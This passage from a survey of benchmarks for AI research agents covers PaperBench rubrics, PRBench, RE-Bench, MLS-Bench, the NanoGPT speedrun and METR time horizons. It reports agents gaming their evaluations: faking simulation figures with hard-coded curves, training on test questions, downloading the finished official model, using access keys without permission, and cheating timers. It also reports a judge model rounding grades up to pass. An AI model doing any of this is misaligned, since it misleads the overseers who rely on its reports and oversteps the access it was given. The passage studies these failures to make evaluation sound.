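Code-Dev, the cheaper version of PaperBench, keeps only the code leaves. Grading costs about $10 per paper, and the agent no longer needs a graphics processor. However, the judge is least accurate on these leaves. Starace and colleagues also point out that, in practice, nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it.

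Developers of agent systems often use Code-Dev to compare them. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 73.7, and *DeepRepro* (2026) reports 75.09 for another system. The system in *DeepCode* (2025) scored 73.5 on all 20 papers. On three of them it averaged 75.9, against 72.4 for the best of three attempts by PhD-level specialists. Its developers concluded that it could surpass expert-level performance.

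That conclusion is too strong. The 3.5-point lead is smaller than the stated uncertainty in DeepCode's average, which is 4.5 points. The 72.4 also covers only the code leaves, and the same specialists earned 8.9% on result leaves, so code can score well without reproducing a paper's results. Nobody ran DeepCode's submissions to see whether they would match more of the results. Hu and colleagues warn of "runnable but unfaithful code", which can produce plausible numbers even though the agent has replaced the paper's algorithm with a standard training loop or left out the most important measurement.

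### Rubrics written by a model

PaperBench has only 20 papers, partly because each rubric takes weeks to write. For the 310 tasks in Replica, Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the rubrics from a short general prompt. They hid the original figure from it so that each rubric would focus on the paper's claim rather than details such as axis ranges. Every rubric has the same five headings: how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well it supports the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent behaved honestly. The judge, GPT-5.5, gets ten minutes with the agent's files and transcript and can rerun the code. It scores each heading between 0 and 1, and the final score is the unweighted average.

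The team had researchers who held or were working towards a PhD rank several attempts at each task from best to worst, and paid them £150 per task. They compared these rankings with the judge's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Agreement with people was 0.19 for the rubric judge and 0.15 for a simpler judge that used the same general prompt for every task. Agreement between two people was 0.30. At these levels, the rubric judge and a person would choose the same winner from a random pair of attempts about 60% of the time, and two people would do so about 65% of the time.

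These figures are low partly because the team chose tasks on which its two judges disagreed most. Even so, the task-specific rubric brought the judge only slightly closer to human opinion. It improved consistency more clearly, as two runs of the rubric judge agreed at 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the simpler judge. Consistency helps in training, where a noisy reward does harm, but a consistent judge can still be wrong.

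Regrading with one rubric also underestimates the uncertainty in a score, because it leaves out the variation between rubrics. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote three rubrics for each coding task. All three sets averaged between 10.4 and 10.5 criteria and divided the weight in nearly the same way. Yet scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as when the judge regraded with the same rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020).

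Still, a judge with an imperfect rubric is probably better than a judge with none. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small, cheap models with a rubric gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive models. Without a rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other. Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer, though, and a scaled-down replication has nothing quite equivalent.

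### High marks without a finished reproduction

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng et al., 2026) tests agents on 30 physics papers from 11 subfields. Specialists at Peking University first reproduced each paper. The agent gets the paper and instructions, writes the simulation from scratch and submits tables of numbers. A grading agent then scores four things: understanding of the method (weight 0.05), correctness of the code (0.30), accuracy of the data (0.60) and completeness of the submission (0.05).

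The best performer, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for method, 43% for code, 21% for data and 92% for completeness. Its overall score was 0.05×78 + 0.30×43 + 0.60×21 + 0.05×92 = 34%. None of the six agents Qiu and colleagues tested had a run that scored above 90% on all four measures.

An agent can earn most of the credit and still fail, because one mistake in a simulation can ruin the output. If an experiment has ten independent steps and an agent gets each one right nine times out of ten, it will complete 90% of the steps on average but all ten only 35% of the time. In one PRBench task, the agent left out a factor of *i*, the imaginary unit, which invalidated a whole array of results. In another, it omitted one standard operation, which shifted a reconstructed light pulse by 500 femtoseconds. Errors like these often produce no warning, and agents rarely traced a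 strange result back to its cause.

Some agents covered up the failure. One wrote much of a simulation of interacting quantum particles, then produced the figures from exponential curves with constants it typed in. Its files met the format requirements and would look complete to anyone who didn't check the numbers. The 60% weight on data limits the score such a submission can get, and the fabricated submissions tended to have very low data scores.

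GPT-5.3-Codex dates from early 2026. Stronger agents finish some papers, but only 80 of the 930 attempts in *PAPERBENCHX* passed the 90% mark.

Partial credit helps separate agents that rarely finish. In the tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, on papers where the agent had to train the model itself, Muse Spark 1.2 got at least a partial result on 23 of 33 papers and MiniMax-M2.7 on 9. Full reproduction rates ranged only from 15% to 27% across the four agents. Partial scores are useful for spotting early signs of an ability, but deciding whether to rely on an agent's replication without checking it requires the number of full reproductions.

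### How much the weights matter

Weights are partly arbitrary. Nothing requires accurate data to earn 60% of the credit, and Starace and colleagues concede that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid. If PRBench's four measures counted equally, the best agent's score would rise from 34% to 58.5%, but all six agents would stay in the same order. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) describes a similar check on three agents, in which four alternative weightings moved the average scores by less than 1.5 points and left the order unchanged.

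Rankings therefore seem fairly reliable among agents that fail in similar ways, but agents with different strengths can swap ranks when the weights change, as the two invented submissions do. Absolute scores are much less reliable, so a claim that an agent "can do a third of the work" depends heavily on the choice of weights.

Evaluators can test their choice of weights by asking a panel of experts which criteria are essential and measuring how closely the weights match their answers, as *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes. In PaperBench, only one expert approved the rubric for each paper, though that expert helped write the paper. Careful weighting appears to be worthwhile, since weights based on importance gave more accurate judgements than equal weights on all four benchmarks tested in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026).

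### Generous judges and persuasive submissions

The choice of judge, like the choice of weights, affects agents' scores more than their ranking. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two model judges graded 989 research reports and agreed on 85.4% of 81,469 checkpoints. One judge's scores were 8 points lower on average, but both judges ranked two agents in the same order whenever the higher-scoring judge put them more than two points apart.

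Rerunning the same judge doesn't reveal this kind of bias. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), each of two judges agreed with itself on at least 93% of items, yet one was more lenient than the other towards every agent. It was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, possibly because it favoured its own developer's models, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

A more worrying error is for a judge to give credit for a convincing account that lacks evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a stress test of model judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard judge's score changed by only 0.25 when the researchers withdrew evidence and by 0.42 when they reversed it. Judges can also identify a problem without penalizing it enough. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a model audited 23 research packages containing planted faults. It correctly flagged one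 type of fault as critical in 22 of them but did not lower the score as far as the rubric required. In 17 cases it rounded the overall grade up just enough to pass.

The remedy suggested there is to have the judge model report findings and to compute the grade from them by a fixed rule. PaperBench already works this way, since the judge gives only yes-or-no answers and a formula computes the score from them. Salunkhe and colleagues also have their judge treat the agent's report as a set of unverified claims, and it can recompute a measurement from the saved outputs. If the judge finds that the agent copied a number from the paper, the scoring program sets the whole score to zero. Three people divided up 396 runs and graded them without seeing the judge's marks, and the judge agreed with them at an F1 of 0.82 on whether the agent had reproduced the result.

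The PaperBench judge is more exposed to misleading claims because, for every kind of leaf, it can read the documentation in which the agent describes its own work. The judge in *SA-Bench* (2026), another replication benchmark, has explicit instructions to score the implementation and ignore promises in the documentation. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes in their own grading, and they recommend testing judges on submissions designed to deceive them.

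### When the paper sets the limit

An agent that reaches a paper's result by a different method can lose credit under a detailed rubric. If it encoded the rewards in the FRE paper with 64 bins and got equally good results, it would still miss the leaf that requires 32. This is partly reasonable, because a replication is supposed to test the method as published. Where a choice is unimportant, the rubric's writers can allow for alternatives, and the specialists who built the *PAPERBENCHX* tasks identified valid ones before any agent started. Salunkhe and colleagues avoid most of the problem by fixing one result in advance and accepting any faithful route to it, though their single grade gives less information about which parts of the work went well.

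A rubric based on a paper's findings also assumes that they are right. To avoid this assumption, Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026) built *ReplicatorBench* from 39 claims in the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already retested on new data. Of these, 19 had failed the retest. Agents earn partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints, and the researchers compare each agent's final verdict with that of the human team. An agent can therefore do well by reporting that a claim did not hold up.

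None of these changes removes the ceiling on a replication score. On PaperBench, an agent that matched every result and then doubled the method's accuracy would get the same 100% as an agent that stopped after matching them. It could score lower if it replaced the published method with its improved one. The ceiling still leaves agents plenty of room to outscore human experts, since the PhDs' best attempts on three papers averaged 41.4%.

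Rubrics for unanswered questions aren't limited by a published result, but they are less complete. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists wrote rubrics for open research problems before seeing any AI-written papers on them. The rubrics closely matched the scientists' later verdicts on the listed requirements. For scientific quality and impact, the rubrics covered 89% of the scientists' points and agreed with their verdicts only 69% of the time. One scientist complained that a paper didn't tell a story, which would be difficult to turn into a pass-or-fail requirement in advance. Evaluators can remove the limit more simply in engineering tasks by measuring something with no fixed maximum, such as how much faster a model trains.

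## Engineering projects with a measured score

An engineering project starts from something that already works, such as a program that trains a small language model. The agent has to improve it, and a second program scores the result on a measure such as speed, accuracy or loss (a number that falls as a model's predictions get better). Nobody has to read the code to grade the work, and the score isn't capped at matching a published result.

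### RE-Bench and the normalised score

METR released RE-Bench in 2024 with seven projects, which it calls environments. Participants speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, write fast GPU code for computing running totals, and repair a model with shuffled embeddings (the numbers that represent each word). They build a language model from a restricted set of mathematical operations, train the small model GPT-2 into a chatbot, and write a scaffold that helps the older model GPT-3.5 solve competition programming problems. In the remaining environment, they use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one. Each participant, human or AI, gets a working starting solution, GPUs and, in most environments, a scoring program they can run at any point to check whether a change helped.

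Seconds and accuracy can't be averaged, so evaluators rescale each result:

normalised score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

The reference is a strong solution that an expert prepared in advance. Suppose a training script takes 100 seconds at the start and the reference takes 40. An agent that cuts the time to 55 seconds scores (55 − 100) / (40 − 100) = 0.75. An agent that beats the expert scores above 1, so one that reaches 30 seconds scores 1.17.

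Converting the score to pass or fail discards much of that information. METR's time-horizon method needs a pass or fail for each attempt, so evaluators choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, the 55-second script and the 30-second script both pass. Once a model passes nearly every attempt, the test is saturated, even if the next model writes far faster scripts. METR (2026) argues for keeping the continuous score, partly because evaluators then need fewer runs to detect a difference between two models.

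A final score also does not show how the agent reached it. RE-Bench tracks scores over time, and *FML-bench* (2026) lists it as one of only two comparable benchmarks that report token cost and running time. This record is useful because agents beat human experts on RE-Bench at short time budgets but lost to them at longer ones.

### Where a benchmark puts its reference

Other measured benchmarks use different references, so a score of 90% can mean very different things. OpenAI's MLE-bench compares agents with human competitors. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) describes its 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The agent prepares the data, trains models and submits a file of predictions, which the evaluators place on the original competition's leaderboard. Some competitions would take a person under two hours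 and others more than ten. A place on the leaderboard is easy to understand, but its value depends on who entered, and people have had years to post solutions to old competitions online.

PostTrainBench gives an agent a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, and ten hours on one H100 to post-train it. Evaluators compare the result with the version the model's developer released. *PostTrainBench* (2026) reports 23.2% for the best agent and 51.1% for the official versions. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, whose official version scored 44.8%. The two results are not quite directly comparable, but the gap seems to be closing.

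Results varied widely across the tests that make up the average. On a test of calling software tools correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol's version of Qwen3-4B scored 93.5% and the official one 84.0%. On difficult open-ended requests, it scored 13.6% and the official one 49.2%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged almost the same as Claude Opus 4.8, although its version scored zero on tool use. Agents probably do best where they can easily generate practice data and check the answers. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which agents post-train a model from start to finish for about $12,000. Once the system handled the mechanics of running experiments, the clearest remaining limit was how little the agents' ideas varied.

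ResearchGym shows why the starting point matters as much as the reference solution. The agent gets a repository containing a baseline method, while the evaluators withhold the better solution from the original paper. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports both the average and the best of three runs. Agents occasionally matched or beat the withheld solution. Many of the best-of-three scores were 0.9 or more after normalisation but still below the baseline's score, so the agent would have done better by changing nothing. Those scores would be negative on a scale that puts the starting point at 0, as RE-Bench's does.

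### Methods that have to work more than once

An agent can raise its score by tuning a program to one dataset, but the improvement may not carry over to others. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning to test whether agents can invent methods that work across settings. In each task the agent may edit only one component, such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training). It sees at least three strong human methods, and the evaluators test its method in at least three settings. Where the agent could raise its score by making the model bigger, the evaluators cap the model's size.

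Their scale puts the worst human method at 0 and the best at 0.5, and where a measure has a natural maximum, the maximum is 1. If x is the agent's result, the score is

((x − worst) / (maximum − worst))^γ

with γ chosen so that the best human method gets exactly 0.5. Suppose the worst method is 60% accurate and the best 90%. Then γ is about 2.4, and an agent that reaches 95%, halving the remaining errors, scores about 0.72. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, which punishes a method that fails in one of them. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

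Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the five models that Lyu and colleagues tested on the full set, averaging 36.0 out of 100. The best human method on each task averaged 42.6, which is below 50 because different methods win in different settings. Opus 4.6 beat the human methods in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimisation. The comparison was hard on the agents because each could run only three tests before submitting, while the human methods came from published research with no such limit. Stronger models have appeared since.

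Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the methods available to them and presented the result as new. A measurement of code similarity supports this finding, as agents scored better the more their code resembled the strong human methods, most clearly for the three weakest models. Weaker models also did better when Lyu and colleagues asked them to tune an existing method rather than create a new one.

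### The NanoGPT speedrun

All of these benchmarks compare agents with human work that somebody chose as a reference, but the NanoGPT speedrun allows comparison with a whole history of human work. In this public contest, hosted by the researcher Keller Jordan, entrants train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), they get eight H100 GPUs and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a held-out sample of FineWeb, a collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8%.

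Entrants may not change the training or validation data, but they may change nearly everything else about the model and its training. One entrant finished in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, by splitting the text into tokens differently. Jordan listed the run as notable but did not count it as a record. Jordan also banned some compiler settings that saved a few seconds of timed training but could add half an hour of untimed preparation. Because two runs of the same program end with slightly different losses, entrants must submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss reaches the target.

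Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the speedrun's training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. In April 2026, METR (2026) classified every record by how original the idea was and where it came from, with Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) helping to read the submissions. Ideas imported directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas adapted from existing work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the speedrun another 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly the overall speedup of 31.

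Most of the gain therefore came from applying what was already known. Upgrading to a new library function for attention, for example, made training about 30% faster. But contributors invented more as they ran out of existing techniques that were easy to apply. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That invention was Muon, an optimizer that developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted.

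Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. Specialist teams built all four agents for this kind of research. METR rated the agents' ideas shallow to moderate, but judged them similar to a random sample of recent human contributions, and four records are too few to establish a difference. One agent, Station, found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings for months, which no human contributor had noticed. The history records only successes, so nobody can tell how many failed attempts came before each record, or how closely people directed the agents.

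### Ten thousand runs, and then no internet

In May 2026, the company Prime Intellect ran AI agents on a newer track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds and lets entrants change only the optimizer and related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of H200 time. Opus reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

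The 2% improvement was real, but the agents relied heavily on people. They could read other entrants' public submissions, and their best recipes used several optimizer changes that human contributors had recently posted. In one round, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent beat the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress, but one early correction mattered a lot because the agents had not understood that they should keep improving on each new record. Opus repeatedly stopped to wait for instructions despite orders to continue. Codex kept going but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

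Agents have also worked on the main track, which is still scored in seconds. Wang (2026) announced in June that AI-driven work at the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs with 18 models on the optimizer track, this time without internet access. Each agent had eight H200s and was told only that a better method existed. The baseline took 3,290 steps, and the latest claim on the public leaderboard, still awaiting approval, was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and that claim.

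| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best verified result | Share of gap closed | Days of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Opus 5 and Kimi K3 matched or beat the May record, this time without reading anyone's submissions. The results also support keeping the continuous score. If any verified improvement on the baseline counted as a pass, 19 of the 20 entries in the full results would pass, although the best saved 564 steps and the weakest 50.

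The ordering near the top is less certain than it looks in the table. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, more than the 35 steps that separated Fable 5 from Opus 5 at that point. The company started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, so the results are closer to a best of three than an average. Fable 5 also ran three times as long as Opus 5, though the company found that these two models led whether it equalised time, experiments or output.

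Nearly all the models had similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method, but the strong models ran their experiments better. Weak models abandoned an idea after one unlucky run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Strong models repeated borderline experiments, went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe changed, and removed components that had stopped helping. Fable 5 eventually began testing pairs of changes that were harmful alone but useful together.

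The company Intology reported a much less favorable result in *NanoGPT-Bench*, where the agents recovered 9.3% of the progress that people had made in five months. The agents had about 2.7 days on one eight-GPU machine, again without internet access. They spent most of their computing power on hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that control how training proceeds, and rarely attempted a new algorithm. Claude Code considered algorithmic changes more often than Codex but still tended not to implement them.

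Intology's 9.3% is a share of the progress made in five months of human records, while Prime Intellect's 81.7% is a share of the distance from a tuned baseline to the latest claim. The best run in August also lasted about three times as long as Intology allowed. Both groups found that agents tended to tune existing methods rather than invent new ones.

### Lucky runs

When a program measures the result, a well-written report can't raise the score, as it can with a model judge. The score can still be too high, most often because of chance. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, the best-scoring one will, on average, look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the starting point. Agents try many changes, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in one METR experiment.

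METR ran six agents on the main speedrun track in July 2026, starting from a record set that March, and let each spend up to $10,000. It then reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. The reruns showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, though both had reported progress. Claude Opus 4.8's final program was about 1.5% faster than the starting point, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster.

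Significance tests help only if the agent can't take them repeatedly. At p < 0.01, if an agent submits 100 programs that just miss the target, about one should pass by luck. In its August runs, Prime Intellect required an average loss of 3.27859 instead of 3.28 over eight runs with fixed random seeds, which cut the chance of a lucky pass to about one in a thousand. The average of eight runs also varies only about a third as much as a single run.

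Noise can also help distinguish good researchers from bad ones. Prime Intellect's instructions to the agents slightly overstated the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise for itself, and those runs cluster at the top of the results.

### Copied solutions and tricks

An agent that recalls a known solution can appear to have invented it. METR's first speedrun experiments started from a record set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, and named one that a contributor had introduced two records after that one. GPT-5.5 cited no source, but several of its changes closely resembled later records. METR discarded those runs and started again from the March 2026 record. It then asked each model about later records, and none identified any.

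The drawback of starting from a recent record is that agents had already helped to set it and had probably made some of the gains that agents find easily. Lyu and colleagues guard against copying differently, by including the strongest known method they can reproduce as a baseline. An agent that only recalls this method therefore matches the best human score but does not beat it.

The rate of reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the task doesn't permit, is harder to estimate because it varies so much with the set-up. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions, and some downloaded the finished official model instead of training their own. Others found access keys and used them without permission to generate training data. In MLS-Bench, some agents beat the best human method by making the model bigger when nothing prevented it. METR's agents tried to cheat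 on early versions of its task, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agent can't edit. It also checks that the model is untrained when the clock starts. Prime Intellect had another model audit its August runs every hour and stopped the audits after hundreds of reports with no cheating.

Many doubtful improvements fall short of outright cheating. Some of METR's agents stopped training as soon as the loss touched the target, or froze part of the network just before the loss reached it. These changes reduce the measured time, but they depend so closely on one exact target that they would probably fail if anything else changed. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes belonged in the shared code. The maintainer would accept about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves real gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer described most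 of the accepted changes as "fiddling with knobs", but considered GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data the best of them.

A hidden test can detect the same problem automatically. Lyu and colleagues ran an automated search that improved methods over many rounds but could see only two of three settings. As the search used more computing power, scores on the two visible settings held steady or rose, while the score on the hidden one fell.

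### Results beyond the experts

When noise, copying and tricks are under control, a project with a measured score can detect work that no expert has done. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested agents on 25 tasks from 20 scientific benchmarks, in fields from ecology to cosmology. The researchers first reproduced the best published result for each task, then measured how far an agent could improve on it. The best agent beat the published result by 11.2% at identifying crop types in images and by 1.5% at classifying short-lived events in the sky. Reporting the best agent for each task makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

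Such a result is more impressive if people had already tried hard to improve the score. A published best result on a specialised benchmark may come from one team that moved on to something else. The speedrun record reflects two years of competition among dozens of contributors, so a 2% gain there may be more impressive than an 11% gain elsewhere.

The value of a speedrun record also depends on whether the improvement carries over to anything people want. Jordan found that the October 2024 speedrun recipe, scaled up to a model 12 times larger, matched an older model's quality for $233 instead of $576. The Muon optimizer was later used to train much larger models. Tricks that depend on the speedrun's exact size and target will not carry over, but this does not lower their score.

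Measured projects leave out the parts of research that come before there is a number to improve. In the speedrun, somebody else had already decided that training speed was worth improving and chosen how to measure it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), from the Princeton group whose agent did good engineering and poor research, puts the speedrun in a separate category from open-ended work because a program checks the result. METR's conditions for a good optimisation task include a clear measure, regular progress and cheap checking, and much of AI R&D meets none of them. For example, a developer may have to spend millions of dollars to learn whether a new training method works on its largest models.

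To recreate that situation, Lyu and colleagues gave each agent the computing power of two full training runs to divide among smaller experiments before committing to a final method. Four of the five models did worse than when they had received the full-size runs, including Claude Opus 4.6, which used a lot of its compute. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its compute. The agents struggled to choose small experiments that would be informative about large ones, a skill the speedrun barely tests because a full run takes minutes.

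Prime Intellect's team could not tell whether the lack of new methods reflects a limit of the models or the nature of the speedrun. Both explanations are plausible. The speedrun rewards every small, reliable gain, so an agent has little reason to spend three days on an idea that will probably fail.

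## Comparing agents with experts by time and cost

Whether an agent matches human experts depends on how much time and money each gets. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin et al., 2025) compared agents built on the public models of the time with 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts at its seven engineering projects. With two hours per project, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

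A fourfold lead early in a project can be a small absolute difference, because early scores are low. If the experts average 0.05 after two hours and the agents average 0.20, the agents score four times as high, but both groups are still much closer to the starting solution (0) than to the reference solution (1).

The 32-hour figure for experts in RE-Bench combines several eight-hour attempts, so no expert worked on a project for 32 hours. One person with four days might have done better by learning from the first day's failures, but the RE-Bench data can't show whether this is true.

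The reference solution is better than what a typical expert produces in eight hours. In that time, 82% of expert attempts improved on the starting solution, but only 24% matched or beat the reference. An agent that scores 1 has therefore done better than about three quarters of these attempts.

The crossing point has almost certainly moved since then. METR reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 passed four of the RE-Bench tasks in 86% to 100% of attempts, up from 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

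### Machine-learning PhDs against o1

Starace and colleagues gave people much longer to work on PaperBench. They hired eight people who had or were working towards a machine-learning PhD, screening them by CV and a technical test. Participants got the papers they felt most confident about, and the team collected three independent attempts at each of four papers. Participants worked part-time over four weeks and logged their hours, including the hours when experiments ran unattended.

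OpenAI's o1 ran for 36 hours on the scaffold that prevents early stopping and made most of its progress in the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, but overtook o1 after about 24 hours. On the three papers where people worked for 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

This comparison favours the human participants. Their score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average of three runs. After the first week, the team extended only the leading attempt on each paper. The participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so 41.4% is what specialists achieved with the AI tools of early 2025. Specialists with today's tools would presumably do better, so human baselines also go out of date.

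In the early hours, though, the comparison favours o1, because the team took the early human scores from snapshots of work in progress, and someone with four weeks has little reason to have anything presentable after three hours. METR raised this problem in July 2026, in a comparison of ways to measure ability. A person who expects to work for a day plans differently from one who expects a week, so a snapshot of a long attempt isn't equivalent to a short attempt. RE-Bench's two-hour human scores probably have the same flaw, because all the experts were making eight-hour attempts.

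Agents may also leave some of their time and budget unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes tests by Kapoor's group in which both agents spent less than half of their model-fee budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

The ranking of agents against each other can depend on the deadline. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports results for 15 agents given an hour for each scientific computing task. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes and finished ahead, with 67.1% against 63.1%, but cost more than twice as much per task ($7.90 against $3.56). The ten-minute scores are snapshots of the one-hour runs, so an agent that knew it had only ten minutes might have done better.

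### Keeping the best of several attempts

It costs little to run another copy of an agent, so evaluators often run one several times and keep the best result. This is called best-of-k, where k is the number of runs. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

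Suppose an agent succeeds on each run with probability p = 0.1. The chance that 16 independent runs all fail is 0.9^16, or about 0.19, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.81.

That 0.81 chance is only useful if the agent can tell which run succeeded. On most RE-Bench projects it can, because it has the scoring program and can submit its highest-scoring version. A person with several drafts could do the same. On PaperBench, the agent never sees the rubric. If it picked one of its 16 attempts at random, its chance of success would be 0.1. If it could identify a successful attempt half the time when there was one, its chance would be about 0.4. An evaluator who grades all 16 attempts and reports the best one uses information the agent wouldn't have in real use.

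METR's comparison cites earlier work on AlphaCode, a programming model whose accuracy rose from close to zero with one try to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Programs are easy to check by running them. Without an automatic check, the usual methods of choosing among attempts stop improving results after several hundred attempts.

The formula also overstates the benefit of retrying when the agent can't do some of the tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, but 16 runs would solve only about 49% of the tasks, not 81%. Real agents show a similar pattern. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the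 rest. Extra runs help only with the last group.

Retrying an agent that often fails can still cost less than hiring an expert. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so an agent that costs $30 per attempt and succeeds a tenth of the time costs $300 per success. An expert who charges $150 an hour and needs eight hours costs $1,200. But if the expert has to spend an hour checking each attempt, checking ten attempts adds $1,500, and it would be cheaper for the expert to do the task.

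### Who the experts are

Experts in these comparisons differ considerably in preparation. The contractors METR hires to time its tasks are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and the software contractors have more experience than the others. They start each task without prior context and get the same instructions as the agent. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

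PaperBench participants, by contrast, had or were pursuing a PhD and worked on papers in areas they knew. An advantage measured over one of these groups doesn't imply an advantage over the other, and neither group resembles the people who know a company's training code best.

METR asks its contractors to finish as quickly as possible, but it is hard to keep someone motivated through a long task they may never complete. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR gave little weight to its own data on human reliability because people had weak incentives on the long tasks. If the contractors gave up too easily, the comparison could make models look more capable relative to people than they are.

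Few evaluators measure long efforts. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original measurements took contractors eight hours or less. In 2026 METR also complained that most tests of AI R&D have either no human baseline or one of only eight or 40 hours. PaperBench's 48 hours is therefore long by the field's standards, although a real research project can take months.

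Measurements of team efforts are even rarer, and the NanoGPT speedrun is probably the closest example. METR estimates that its contributors spent about 1,650 hours on successful records over two years. Ten of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speedup. Contributors also discussed ideas with each other. One told METR that they spent about 500 hours in a year thinking about the speedrun and discussing ideas, some of which led to later records. A contractor working alone has no such help, so an agent that beats one contractor may still be well behind a research group.

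### Ability measured in human hours

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses human working time as a scale of difficulty. It comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours. The agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

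chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and β sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 33% on an eight-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

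The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade, so an agent with a four-hour horizon can't necessarily do other work that takes a person four hours.

The time horizon's main weakness is that it is poorly measured for long tasks, the range the best models have now reached. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours, and METR now warns on its page that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

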